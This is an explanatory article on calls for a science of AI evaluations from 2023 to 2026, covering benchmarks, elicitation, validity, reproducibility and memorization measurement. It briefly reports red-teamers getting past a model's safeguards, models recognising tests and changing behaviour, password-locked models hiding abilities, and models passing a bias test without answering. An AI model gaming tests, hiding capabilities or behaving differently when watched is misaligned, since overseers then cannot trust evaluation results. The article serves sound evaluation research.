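# Calls for a science of AI evaluations, 2023 to 2026

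## What is an AI evaluation, and why did people ask for a science of it?

An AI evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what effects it has when people use it. Developers run evaluations while they build a model and publish some of the results in a system card, a report released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. Governments, academics and third-party evaluators (organizations that test models they did not develop) also run them. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, meant for comparing systems. From 2023 on, safety organizations, academic groups, government institutes and standards bodies said that evaluations were not rigorous enough for the decisions based on them. Several of them asked for a "science" of evaluations.

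### From prompt to published claim

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models with 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. One sample item uses made-up units. Four daps are worth 7 yaps, 5 yaps are worth 3 baps, and the model has to say how many daps make 42 baps. The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30. (42 baps are 70 yaps, and 70 yaps are 40 daps, so the answer is C.)

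The prompt starts with a line naming the subject, followed by up to five solved examples, the question with its lettered options, and the word "Answer:". In the original set-up, the model gives a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D without writing any working, and the evaluator takes the most probable letter as the answer. The score is the percentage of right answers over the whole exam. Random guessing scores about 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert level at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

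Two and a half years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. The abstract summarizes this and many other results as "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks". That summary is based mostly on exams written for people, such as a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, and OpenAI added that the model was less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios. Whether 86.4% on MMLU is human level depends on which humans are used for comparison, since it is far above the crowd workers' score and a little below the estimated score for experts.

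An agent task takes longer to run and is harder to grade. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 agent tasks based on problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. In one task, a user complains that a diagram tool ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The agent receives the complaint and the project's code from before the fix, and has to submit a code change. The evaluator then runs tests that the agent never sees. Some failed on the old code and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. The task counts as failed if any test fails.

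This task is also flawed because its tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the complaint. A correct fix fails if it gives the function another name.

The score is the share of the 500 tasks that the agent passes, and the best result rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over the six months to February 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cited such results to show their models' progress. A score of 80.9% means that the agent's changes passed the tests that came with the problems in 80.9% of these 500 cases. A reader could easily take it to mean something broader, that an agent can resolve four in five real software problems.

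### Kinds of evaluation

The exam and the coding task both test capability, meaning what a model can do at its best. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could seriously help someone cause harm, such as through a biological or cyber attack, or that would let a model act harmfully by itself. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine such abilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, including cyber-offense, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. They also wanted tests of propensity, which check whether a model that could do harm tends to do it, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it.

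Propensity needs different mathematics from capability. In the standard model that AI researchers borrow from educational testing, the chance of success on a task is $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$, where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ a function that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a tendency such as caution, too much can be as bad as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between a certain 10 dollars, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The average payoffs are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so a very cautious model and a reckless one both choose badly. Their formula multiplies two curves,

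$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta-b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u-\theta)),$$

which gives a hill: success is likely only while the tendency $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$ ($A$ scales the top of the hill to 1). Propensities that they estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on tasks they had held back, and predictions improved further when they combined propensities with capabilities.

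This work is recent. The formula dates from February 2026, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extended the approach to more traits in October. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, listed propensity evaluations as a new area in its progress report for February.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, usually by getting around its safeguards. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute red-teamed an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got past its built-in safeguards in most cases (Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*). A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less because a more skilled tester might have succeeded. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) called red-teaming "more art than science".

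A human uplift study tests whether people do a task better with the model than without it. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, cites a January 2024 study by the RAND Corporation in which participants planned a hypothetical biological attack. Their own expertise explained the quality of their plans better than access to a language model did. Uplift studies test the actual worry more directly than an exam does, because a model's knowledge of a fact doesn't help an attacker who could find it just as easily online. But their results depend on human factors that are hard to standardize, such as a participant's mood that day. They still measure a proxy, because nobody carries out the attack and the study can show only that someone wrote a better plan.

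### Terms for what can go wrong

A capability test measures only what the testers manage to bring out of a model. *Elicitation* is the use of prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow job) and computing time to get a model's best performance, and when it is weak, the model looks safer than it is. Before METR judged that the models it tested could not copy themselves across the internet, it searched for the most effective prompts, gave the models tools and trained them on parts of the job, according to *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (Henshall, 2024).

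*Construct validity* is whether a test measures the concept it is named after. Some of Anthropic's models once got a perfect score for lack of bias on a test of social stereotypes without answering the questions. *External validity* is whether a result holds outside the test conditions. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written code changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. It found that roughly half would not be accepted into the project, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the reviewers' judgments. METR did not interpret this as a hard limit on the agents' ability, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

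*Reproducibility* is whether others can repeat an evaluation from the reported details and get the same result. Anthropic found that a change as small as replacing (A) with [A] on the MMLU exam could move accuracy by about 5%. Companies also ran the exam in different ways, so two published scores might not be comparable.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. When given a fragment of one SWE-bench Verified problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced the original programmer's fix, which was a main reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *Saturation* is the point at which the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1 had reached 92.3% on MMLU. Large exams of this kind contain some errors in their answer keys, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

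A newer term is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behavior to suit, according to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). This is a particular problem for propensity tests, because good behavior during a test may then be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

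### Why the stakes rose in 2023

A misleading benchmark score did limited damage when benchmarks served mainly to compare research models. In 2023, companies and governments began to base plans on evaluation results. In May, Shevlane and colleagues, whose co-authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that worrying results should be grounds to delay or pause a training run, and should inform whether and how a company releases a model. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommended risk assessments that draw on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It also described existing evaluations as largely "qualitative and bespoke", so the policy proposals depended on better evaluations than were then available.

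Anthropic then published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Under both policies, the company tests a model for dangerous capabilities and must add safeguards or hold the model back if a result exceeds a set threshold. Fifteen companies had also promised the White House that they would test new models for, among other things, the ability to copy themselves. In an October executive order, President Biden told NIST, the US standards agency, to write guidelines for safety testing. Once these were written, companies would have to report their test results to the government.

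In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The 29 signatories of its declaration, including the US and China, agreed that developers of the most powerful systems are responsible for making them safe, including through safety testing and evaluations. Some evaluations by Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests whether models can deceive their users or designers, were shown at the summit. The governments present also commissioned a series of expert reviews, which includes *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). Around the time of the summit, the UK and the US each announced an AI safety institute. By late 2024 the two institutes were testing models before release, though only with the developers' consent.

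People close to the work doubted that the tests were good enough for this use. "The evals are not ready," METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told Henshall in March 2024, and officials at NIST and staff at OpenAI expressed milder doubts. An error matters far more when a test is used to decide whether to release a model than when it is used to rank models on a leaderboard. Missing a dangerous ability can lead to the release of a harmful model, and a false alarm can delay a very valuable product.

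Some people doubted that better tests were the answer. Connor Leahy, who heads the AI safety company Conjecture, told Henshall that nobody should build policy on such early results, because companies have an interest in inflating them. Dan Hendrycks, first author of the MMLU paper and director of the Center for AI Safety, thought the focus on testing drew attention away from liability laws and international cooperation. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, agreed that evaluations should not be the only safety work and would have preferred a halt to building ever-larger models. But without a halt, Barnes argued, a flawed testing plan that a company has published is better than none, because others can push the company to improve it. The calls for a science of evaluations are mostly based on the same premise, that if decisions are going to depend on tests anyway, the tests should be good.

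### Three meanings of "science"

The phrase "science of evaluations" covers three demands that are easy to run together.

One request is for valid measures, meaning tests that capture the ability or tendency in question. The bias test that rewarded models for not answering was not valid, and using ten times as many questions would not have fixed that.

Another request is for evaluators to quantify the uncertainty in their scores. A score is an estimate that would change somewhat with different questions, different wording or another run. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimated score and the true value, measures part of this variation. For a score of 80.9% on 500 tasks, it is about 1.8 percentage points if the tasks behave like independent draws from a larger pool, so a one-point lead over a rival is little evidence of a real difference. The standard error does not account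 for tests that reject correct code.

The remaining demand is for institutions that others can trust. This requires evaluators with enough access and independence, and agreed rules, including official guidance, on what they report. In early 2024 no company had to let METR or anyone else test its models, and an evaluator that criticized a company risked losing access. METR required its staff to sell any financial interests in the developers, but Painter still described its work with the developers as research collaboration, not oversight. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) similarly argues that leaderboards, benchmarks and audits do not yet form an adequate system.

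Progress on one demand does not guarantee progress on the others. An independent institute could run the bias test flawlessly, report a tiny standard error, and still certify a model that never answered a question.

### The main calls by date

- May 2023: Shevlane and colleagues, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*
- 4 October 2023: Anthropic, *Challenges in evaluating AI systems*
- 22 January 2024: Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024)
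- March 2025: *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*

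## What did AI safety organizations ask for?

In October 2023, Anthropic published an account of how hard evaluations are to run, a few weeks after adopting a policy that makes its releases depend on them. The account covered six kinds of evaluation, from multiple-choice tests to outside audits, which Anthropic found the hardest.

Much of the difficulty was engineering work. One of Anthropic's best engineers spent a week setting up the stereotype test that some of its models then passed by not answering. BIG-bench, a collection of 204 evaluations by more than 450 contributors, took a lot of work to install, ran slowly and contained bugs, so Anthropic dropped it. HELM, a test suite run by researchers at Stanford University, needed almost no work from Anthropic, but Anthropic thought its results were misleading about Claude. Stanford used the same prompts for every company's models, and Claude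 sometimes answered oddly without the conversation format it had been trained on. No choice of prompts is neutral, because a uniform prompt puts some models at a disadvantage, and tailored prompts let each developer pick the one that gives its model the best score.

The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, tested Anthropic's models for abilities such as copying themselves and resisting shutdown. To protect the test, the auditors told Anthropic little about their method. Anthropic later concluded that it could have helped them find more worrying behavior if it had known more, because most people who know how to get top performance from a model work at AI companies. An auditor that withholds details from the developer may therefore run a weaker test.

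Anthropic asked policymakers to fund research into what makes an evaluation repeatable and useful, and to prefer one good evaluation to ten weaker ones. It also asked for easy-to-install software for existing tests, more money for NIST, and a public safety leaderboard modeled on NIST's tests of face-recognition products. It wanted legal protection for companies that test models for national-security risks, since a model might output legally controlled information.

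### Apollo's call for a science

Apollo Research made the broader demand in January 2024. Part of its reasoning was legal. A decision not to release a model can cost a company a lot of money, and the company may challenge it in court, where the evaluation behind the decision would have to withstand hostile scrutiny. Apollo thought current evaluations would not. It compared them with the tests manufacturers run on aircraft and shoes, such as bending a shoe repeatedly to check for fatigue. It also used the history of aviation to describe how a field matures.

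| Stage | Aviation | State of the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Nascent | Early 20th century, when pioneers mainly tried to get planes to fly reliably | Few or no agreed practices; researchers explore procedures and define basic terms |
| Maturing | About 1920 to 1950, including the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of an international aviation body in 1944 | Informal agreement on norms, too loose for comprehensive laws |
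| Mature | After about 1960 | Formal standards, statistical confidence estimates, and defined consequences for each result |

Apollo placed tests for dangerous capabilities near the start of this path and thought that tests for fairness and bias had come further. In a mature field, it wrote, evaluators should be able to answer six questions:

1. What precisely does the evaluation measure, and do people agree that this is a good way to measure it?
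2. How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover?
3. How well do the results hold under other conditions?
4. How can evaluators make reruns give the same result?
5. Does it support a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome has a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 in normal use?
6. How accurately do results on current systems predict the behavior of future ones?

Apollo reduced these to two research problems: whether evaluators measure the right quantity, and how far anyone can trust the result. Its example of a wrong quantity was a test for violent language built from the most obvious cases, which would miss subtler ones. It suggested testing the definition by searching systematically for edge cases it gets wrong. To make results more trustworthy, it wanted significance tests strict enough to support a claim that a model is above a threshold with a p-value below 0.00001.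 It also wanted to know whether the gap between what prompting and fine-tuning can draw out of a model follows a regular law.

Apollo asked public bodies, including the National Science Foundation, NIST and the AI safety institutes, to fund this research through grants. It also asked the large AI companies to pay for some of it, since they benefit from better methods. It wanted researchers, companies and lawmakers to meet early, for instance in workshops where they could agree on basic terms. It did not ask developers to open their models to outside testers or to report their tests in a standard way, so the post has little on independence.

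### How much the prompt matters

Apollo's most striking number came from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They kept the wording and solved examples of each task fixed and changed only the layout, such as capital letters, spacing, or (A) in place of [A]. For each task, they subtracted the accuracy under the worst layout from the accuracy under the best. The largest difference was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta.

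That was the extreme case. The median spread was 7.5 points, though the true spreads are probably larger because only ten layouts were sampled per task. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. The typical effect is close to what Anthropic reported for MMLU, which was a "~5% change" that Apollo quoted as five percentage points. A difference of a few points can still reverse a comparison between models. When either the 13B or the 70B version of LLaMA-2 led the other by at least two points under one layout, it trailed by at least two points under another layout about 14% of the time.

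Part of the effect comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompts on a set of science questions and compared the usual automatic scoring with a second language model that judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when the second model judged the answers. The automatic method compared the probabilities that the tested model gave to the answer options. Sclar and colleagues got their main results the same way, so the criticism also applies to their 76-point figure.

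It doesn't eliminate the problem, though. Human annotators checked answers to 300 questions across the study's six benchmarks, and for 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 prompts changed whether the answer was right. Such changes can cancel out when results are averaged.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Padding the prompt with stray characters such as quotation marks no longer had much effect on these two, lowering their average scores over six benchmarks by less than two points even in the worst variant. Typos and broken or merged words did more harm, lowering Claude Opus 4.5's scores by up to 6.5 points and GPT-5's by up to 9.3. Across all the models, a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. However, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and the team ran each test only once, so some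 of the instability may be ordinary randomness.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

Apollo's other main example was a contest on MMLU. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its new models, gave Gemini Ultra 90.0% on the exam and GPT-4 87.3%. The winner depended on the prompting method:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned answers, majority vote | 85.0% | 87.3% |
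| 32 reasoned answers, used only if enough agree | 90.0% | 87.3% |

In the last method, the model works through each question 32 times. If the share of matching answers passes a threshold that Google set using separate questions, the evaluator counts the matching answer. Otherwise the evaluator uses the answer the model gives without writing out any reasoning. According to Apollo Research, Microsoft regained a narrow lead for GPT-4 within days by using another prompting technique.

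Before anyone tried the last method, a careful evaluator would have put Gemini Ultra's ability at about 85%. The model did not change, yet its score rose by five points. Write $s(M,e)$ for the score of model $M$ under elicitation method $e$. An evaluator tries a set of methods $T$, while users, or thieves who steal the model, can draw on a larger set $E$. Then

$$\max_{e \in T} s(M,e) \;\le\; \max_{e \in E} s(M,e).$$

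The left side is the test result, which gives only a lower bound on the right side, the quantity that matters for safety. As with red-teaming, a failure shows only that the methods tried did not succeed. Adding questions makes the left side more precise, but only a better search for methods can close the gap.

As a partial remedy, Apollo suggested reporting how much computation the best known method needs to draw out a behavior for the first time. Evaluators would then report that a given amount of effort was not enough to produce the behavior, instead of claiming that the model is incapable of it. A better method could still quickly make the figure obsolete.

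Some readers thought Apollo worried too much about upper bounds. One argued that a demonstration of a model copying itself across the internet would influence policymakers even without proof of what other models cannot do. The reader also pointed out that aircraft are safe because engineers know the conditions in which they will fly. Apollo replied that it cared about demonstrations too, but that when a release depends on passing the tests, it expected people to treat "we ran all the evals and didn't find anything" as evidence of safety, whatever the testers said about the limits of that result.

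### METR's procedure

In March 2024, METR (2024) published guidelines for getting test results closer to the limit of what a model can do. The evaluator divides the tasks into a practice set and a test set, gives the model tools and some basic fine-tuning, and reads its failures on the practice tasks to find out why each happened.

Some failures are spurious, meaning that they have little to do with the model's ability and have an easy fix that works across tasks. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds. The evaluator fixes the problem and reruns the task, or counts it as a success, even on the test set. Refusals can be counted this way because a small amount of fine-tuning usually removes them, and anyone who stole the model could do that. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.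 The evaluator tries to fix real failures on the practice set, but counts any that remain on the test set as failures. METR also described tradeoffs, where a fix helps on one task but may hurt on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of its computing budget, while one that checks less may make mistakes.

At the end of the procedure, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR wanted a second team to test that declaration by trying to beat the score. It also suggested trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

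METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It acknowledged that evaluators could overestimate a model by mistaking a real failure for a spurious one, or underestimate it if a fixable weakness never showed up as a recognizable failure. The method also takes time. Later in 2024, METR had about ten days with early versions of OpenAI's o1 and could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. Small changes to the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. That September, METR asked the US AI Safety Institute to expand the institute's draft guidance on elicitation.

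The example protocol that METR (2024) released alongside the guidelines turns test results into a number that a developer could base a decision on. It deals with AI systems that could carry out harmful tasks on their own, and METR designed it for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level $k$ runs from roughly $4^k$ to $4^{k+1}$ minutes, so level 0 covers 1 to 4 minutes and level 6 covers 64 to 256 hours. Making a convincing phishing site is a level 3 task. A level 6 task is to find a weakness in a network, write a worm that exploits it and turn the network into a botnet.

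If $r_k$ is the average success rate at level $k$, the "horizon" in hours is

$$H = \frac{4^{S}}{60}, \qquad S = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_6.$$

In one of METR's made-up examples, an agent has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. These add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. A single number can leave out what matters most, however. A second agent completes 20% of the month-long tasks but is unreliable on short ones, and its horizon is 2.8 hours. A third completes no task longer than 16 hours, yet its horizon is 8.2 hours. The third agent is more dangerous on the protocol's scale, even though the second is the only one of the three that might build the botnet.

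Under the protocol, if the 95% confidence interval around the score includes the danger threshold, the evaluator must either repeat all the tasks until the interval excludes the threshold, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as over the threshold. METR was much less sure where thresholds should be. It thought a horizon below one hour made a catastrophe unlikely (a risk of no more than 0.1%), even if the developer released the model or scaled it up fourfold. For longer horizons, it had no recommendations it felt able to defend.

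### Objections

The *AI Evaluation Digest*, a newsletter for researchers in the field, welcomed Apollo's post but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel" (*2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024)). Apollo had credited earlier work, including audits by fairness researchers and decades of machine-learning benchmarks, and recommended learning from physics and statistics. Psychologists have measured hidden abilities for a century, but their methods appeared only in the post's list of further papers.

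Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argued for those methods at length. On a test made up of mazes, most AI benchmarks would report the percentage solved, which rises if the testers add easy mazes. Burden prefers to estimate an underlying ability, such as the largest maze the system can reliably solve, because that figure doesn't depend on the mix of mazes and predicts whether the system will solve a new one. Educational testing offers mathematics for making such estimates, and animal psychology offers the practice of ruling out simpler explanations before crediting an animal with a higher ability.

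Burden also described the limits of borrowing. A puzzle test called Raven's matrices measures reasoning well in people, but in the 1990s specialized programs with no general intelligence outscored most people on it. Educational testing usually estimates a question's difficulty from a large and fairly stable population of test takers, whereas there are few leading AI models and they change constantly.

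Burden also criticized "evals", as METR, Apollo and the AI companies practice them, as mostly a search for faults. In this view, once a developer fine-tunes a model to remove a fault, testers in effect face a new model and have to start again. Burden also thought the label "dangerous capability" was misleading, because the same skill can be used to write malware or defend against it, and having a skill doesn't show how likely a model is to use it. METR's guidelines contain an answer to this last point. If someone can steal a model or fine-tune it for harm, its current good behavior offers little protection, so testers need to know its capabilities.

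Other readers found "evals" too broad a category for one science. One suggested reading "experiment" wherever Apollo had written "eval", to show how much the word covers, and proposed calling for a science of capability evaluations instead. Apollo partly agreed and said it had struggled to define the scope. But a narrower title would have made people ask why it left out propensity tests, and evaluators need reasons to trust every kind of result. The reader's objection holds at least for methods, since METR's rule of counting a refusal as a success makes sense in a capability test but would ruin a test of whether a model refuses.

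The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, doubted that many evaluations were worth building. Ngo often saw proposals that failed all four of the thread's criteria: testers can measure the property rigorously, the test gives useful readings over a wide range of ability, the ability clearly worries people, and the result leads to a useful response. Ngo argued that if nobody knows what action a test should trigger, working that out is often more valuable than building the test. METR's protocol gives useful readings over a wide range because its score is continuous. It names the decisions a result should inform, such as whether to release a model or train a larger one, but leaves most of the thresholds blank.

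Ngo thought that tests of whether AI can automate AI research would alarm only people who already feared a catastrophe. One reader replied that many people dismiss the danger because it sounds like science fiction, and that automated research would make it sound less like fiction.

### Which of Apollo's questions have answers today

Evaluators are best able to answer the question about reruns. They can publish their exact prompts and scoring rules and repeat each task. Repetition matters because METR saw large differences between runs of the same agent on the same task, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Better scoring also helps. When Hua and colleagues switched to a judge model on the science questions, the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

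Existing methods only partly address coverage and robustness. Software from Sclar and colleagues and from Romanou and colleagues can show how a score changes when the prompt changes in form but not in meaning. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on the whole range of inputs, however. Burden notes that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can differ. Ten features with five values each make almost 10 million combinations. Results can also fail to carry over to real work, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

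In theory, about 30,000 independent trials without a failure would support, with 95% confidence, a guarantee that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. But the trials would have to be a fair sample of normal use, and the model would have to behave the same way in testing as it does otherwise.

There is still no general agreement on what evaluations measure. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in 2026, which shows that agreement on even a single test can end quickly.

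Predicting what future systems will do is also an unsolved problem. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that testers can experiment on an existing model but can only infer what a future one will do. METR designed its horizon score partly so that developers could extrapolate it to larger models, but when METR published the protocol, it had not yet checked whether the score rises smoothly with computing power.

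## What did academic researchers say was wrong with AI tests?

Academic critics attributed much of the trouble to tests being named after ambiguous words. "Reasoning", "bias" and "memorization" each have several meanings, and a score is hard to interpret until someone specifies which one it reflects. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), Wallach, Desai and colleagues noted that social scientists have measured contested ideas such as democracy and ideology for over fifty years, and proposed that AI researchers borrow their method. Their longer *Position* paper (2025) appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

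### Four levels from a word to a score

Wallach and colleagues adapted a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. It has four levels:

- The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a word.
- The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, which states what to look for and how the observations combine.
- The *measurement instrument* is the procedure for looking, such as a scoring rule, an automatic classifier or instructions for human raters.
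- The *measurements* are the results for single instances, such as one label for each output of a model. An evaluator can then combine them into an overall score.

In their view, AI researchers tend to jump straight from the background concept to an instrument. Two popular tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only broadly, so crowd workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype.

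Memorization is another of their examples, and it matters in court because authors are suing AI companies over the use of their books. The background concept is broad. It could cover any training text that appears in any use of a model, or only text that an adversary can recover efficiently, and it could include translations. Anyone measuring memorization also has to decide how long a match must be to count, such as 30 or 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

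Copyright law doesn't settle the meaning, because it raises separate questions about a model and its outputs. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) distinguish these questions in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. A model that stores a book may itself be an illegal copy, even if nobody can extract the text. Whether its outputs infringe depends on what it produces and how often.

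For their systematized concept, they gave a model 50 tokens from a book and asked how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted, and therefore memorized, if the probability was at least 0.1%. That sounds low, but the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}.$$

A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance reproduces the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. Even a 0.1% chance of reproducing it requires a geometric average of about 87% per token, which is very unusual for text the model has not stored.

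They used a program that moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated $p$ at every step, which gives about 27,000 measurements for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one passage with a probability above a chosen threshold.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of the first *Harry Potter* book was 90.89% at a threshold of 1% and 43.26% at 50%. For *Sandman Slim*, by a writer who sued Meta, the figures were 0.38% and 0.12%. Across random passages from the whole collection of books, the model had memorized only about 0.6%, so a plaintiff could accurately cite 91% and a defendant 0.6%.

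The team also ran the procedure on a novel published after the model's training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached even $10^{-13}$%, which is good evidence that the procedure rarely misclassifies chance matches as memorization.

### Two percentages that cannot be compared

In 2026, the paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Its tests have little in common with those behind the *Harry Potter* result, so the finding isn't clear confirmation of that result.

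| | Cooper and colleagues | *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The preceding 50 tokens of the book | A plot summary about half as long as the excerpt |
| What counts as a match | The exact next 50 tokens, about 37 words | Any run of at least five words found anywhere in the book |
| Attempts | None needed; the program calculates the probability | 100 outputs per excerpt, with all matches pooled |
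| High result | 90.89% of *Harry Potter* at a threshold of 1% | 85–90% of a book |

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argued that the second method cannot tell memorized text from coincidental matches. Many writers could produce "two cups on the table", and a good model can rebuild a phrase from the names and events in a summary. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the method gave coverage of 20–51%, although no single output shared more than 20 consecutive words with its excerpt.

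Cooper has a stake in the dispute because he or she developed the rival measure and co-wrote the papers with Wallach, but the criticism is specific and others can check it. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to about 460 words, are genuine. The note became public because people involved in lawsuits wanted to cite the coverage figures as evidence.

Both papers explain how they calculate their percentages, but there is a gap in the systematized concept, which should explain why a match of a given length shows that the model stored the text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* requires matches long enough to make chance unlikely, but a five-word minimum doesn't meet that requirement. A judge who sees only the word "memorization" and two similar percentages can't detect this problem.

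Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tried to fill the gap by comparing training text with similar text the model had never seen. The open model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed about 7.5% of ten-token passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. It also completed about 1.8% of passages from newer articles, so roughly 24% of the apparent hits were false positives. The researchers call a passage memorized if its probability is higher than unseen text can explain, and *extractable* only if it is also nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. When they tested Llama on books, the probability threshold for memorization was as low as $10^{-27}$, so a model can store passages that no user will ever see. The new definitions fit the two legal questions better than a single percentage does.

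Wallach and colleagues list seven ways to check a measurement. An evaluator can ask whether it looks reasonable, covers the whole definition of the concept, agrees with other measures of that concept, differs from measures of other concepts, fits known facts, predicts outcomes outside the test, and has acceptable consequences when used. They also say that writing the definition down lets an author or a judge object to it without reading the code.

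### Lessons from cars, aircraft and medicine

A well-defined test can still be useless if nobody runs it in the right setting or acts on the result. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Laura Weidinger, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and eight co-authors, including Wallach, examine this wider problem. They credit fixed benchmarks with helping researchers pursue common goals. But a benchmark leaves out the people who use a system and where they use it, so it gives no assurance about how the system will perform for a particular profession or group of users. New models can also make a benchmark obsolete within months. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. Audits and red-teaming can examine one system closely, but they rarely scale.

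Other industries had similar problems, and Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from them.

Tests have to track real-world risks, before and after release. Engineers try out aircraft designs in simulations, and drug companies test in stages to protect patients. Some side effects appear only once a drug is widely used, so doctors and manufacturers report them to public databases. One US database helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17.

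Measures also have to change as people learn more. Early work on car safety tried to prevent drivers' mistakes through training, licenses and laws against drunk driving. When deaths kept rising, attention moved to how well cars protected their occupants in a crash. Europe later broadened the idea of a safe car to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

Finally, somebody has to pay for the work and enforce the results. After a 1966 law, a US federal agency set vehicle standards, monitored features such as braking, and got millions of defective vehicles and tires recalled. In a 2015 report, the agency estimated that 613,501 lives had been saved between 1960 and 2012.

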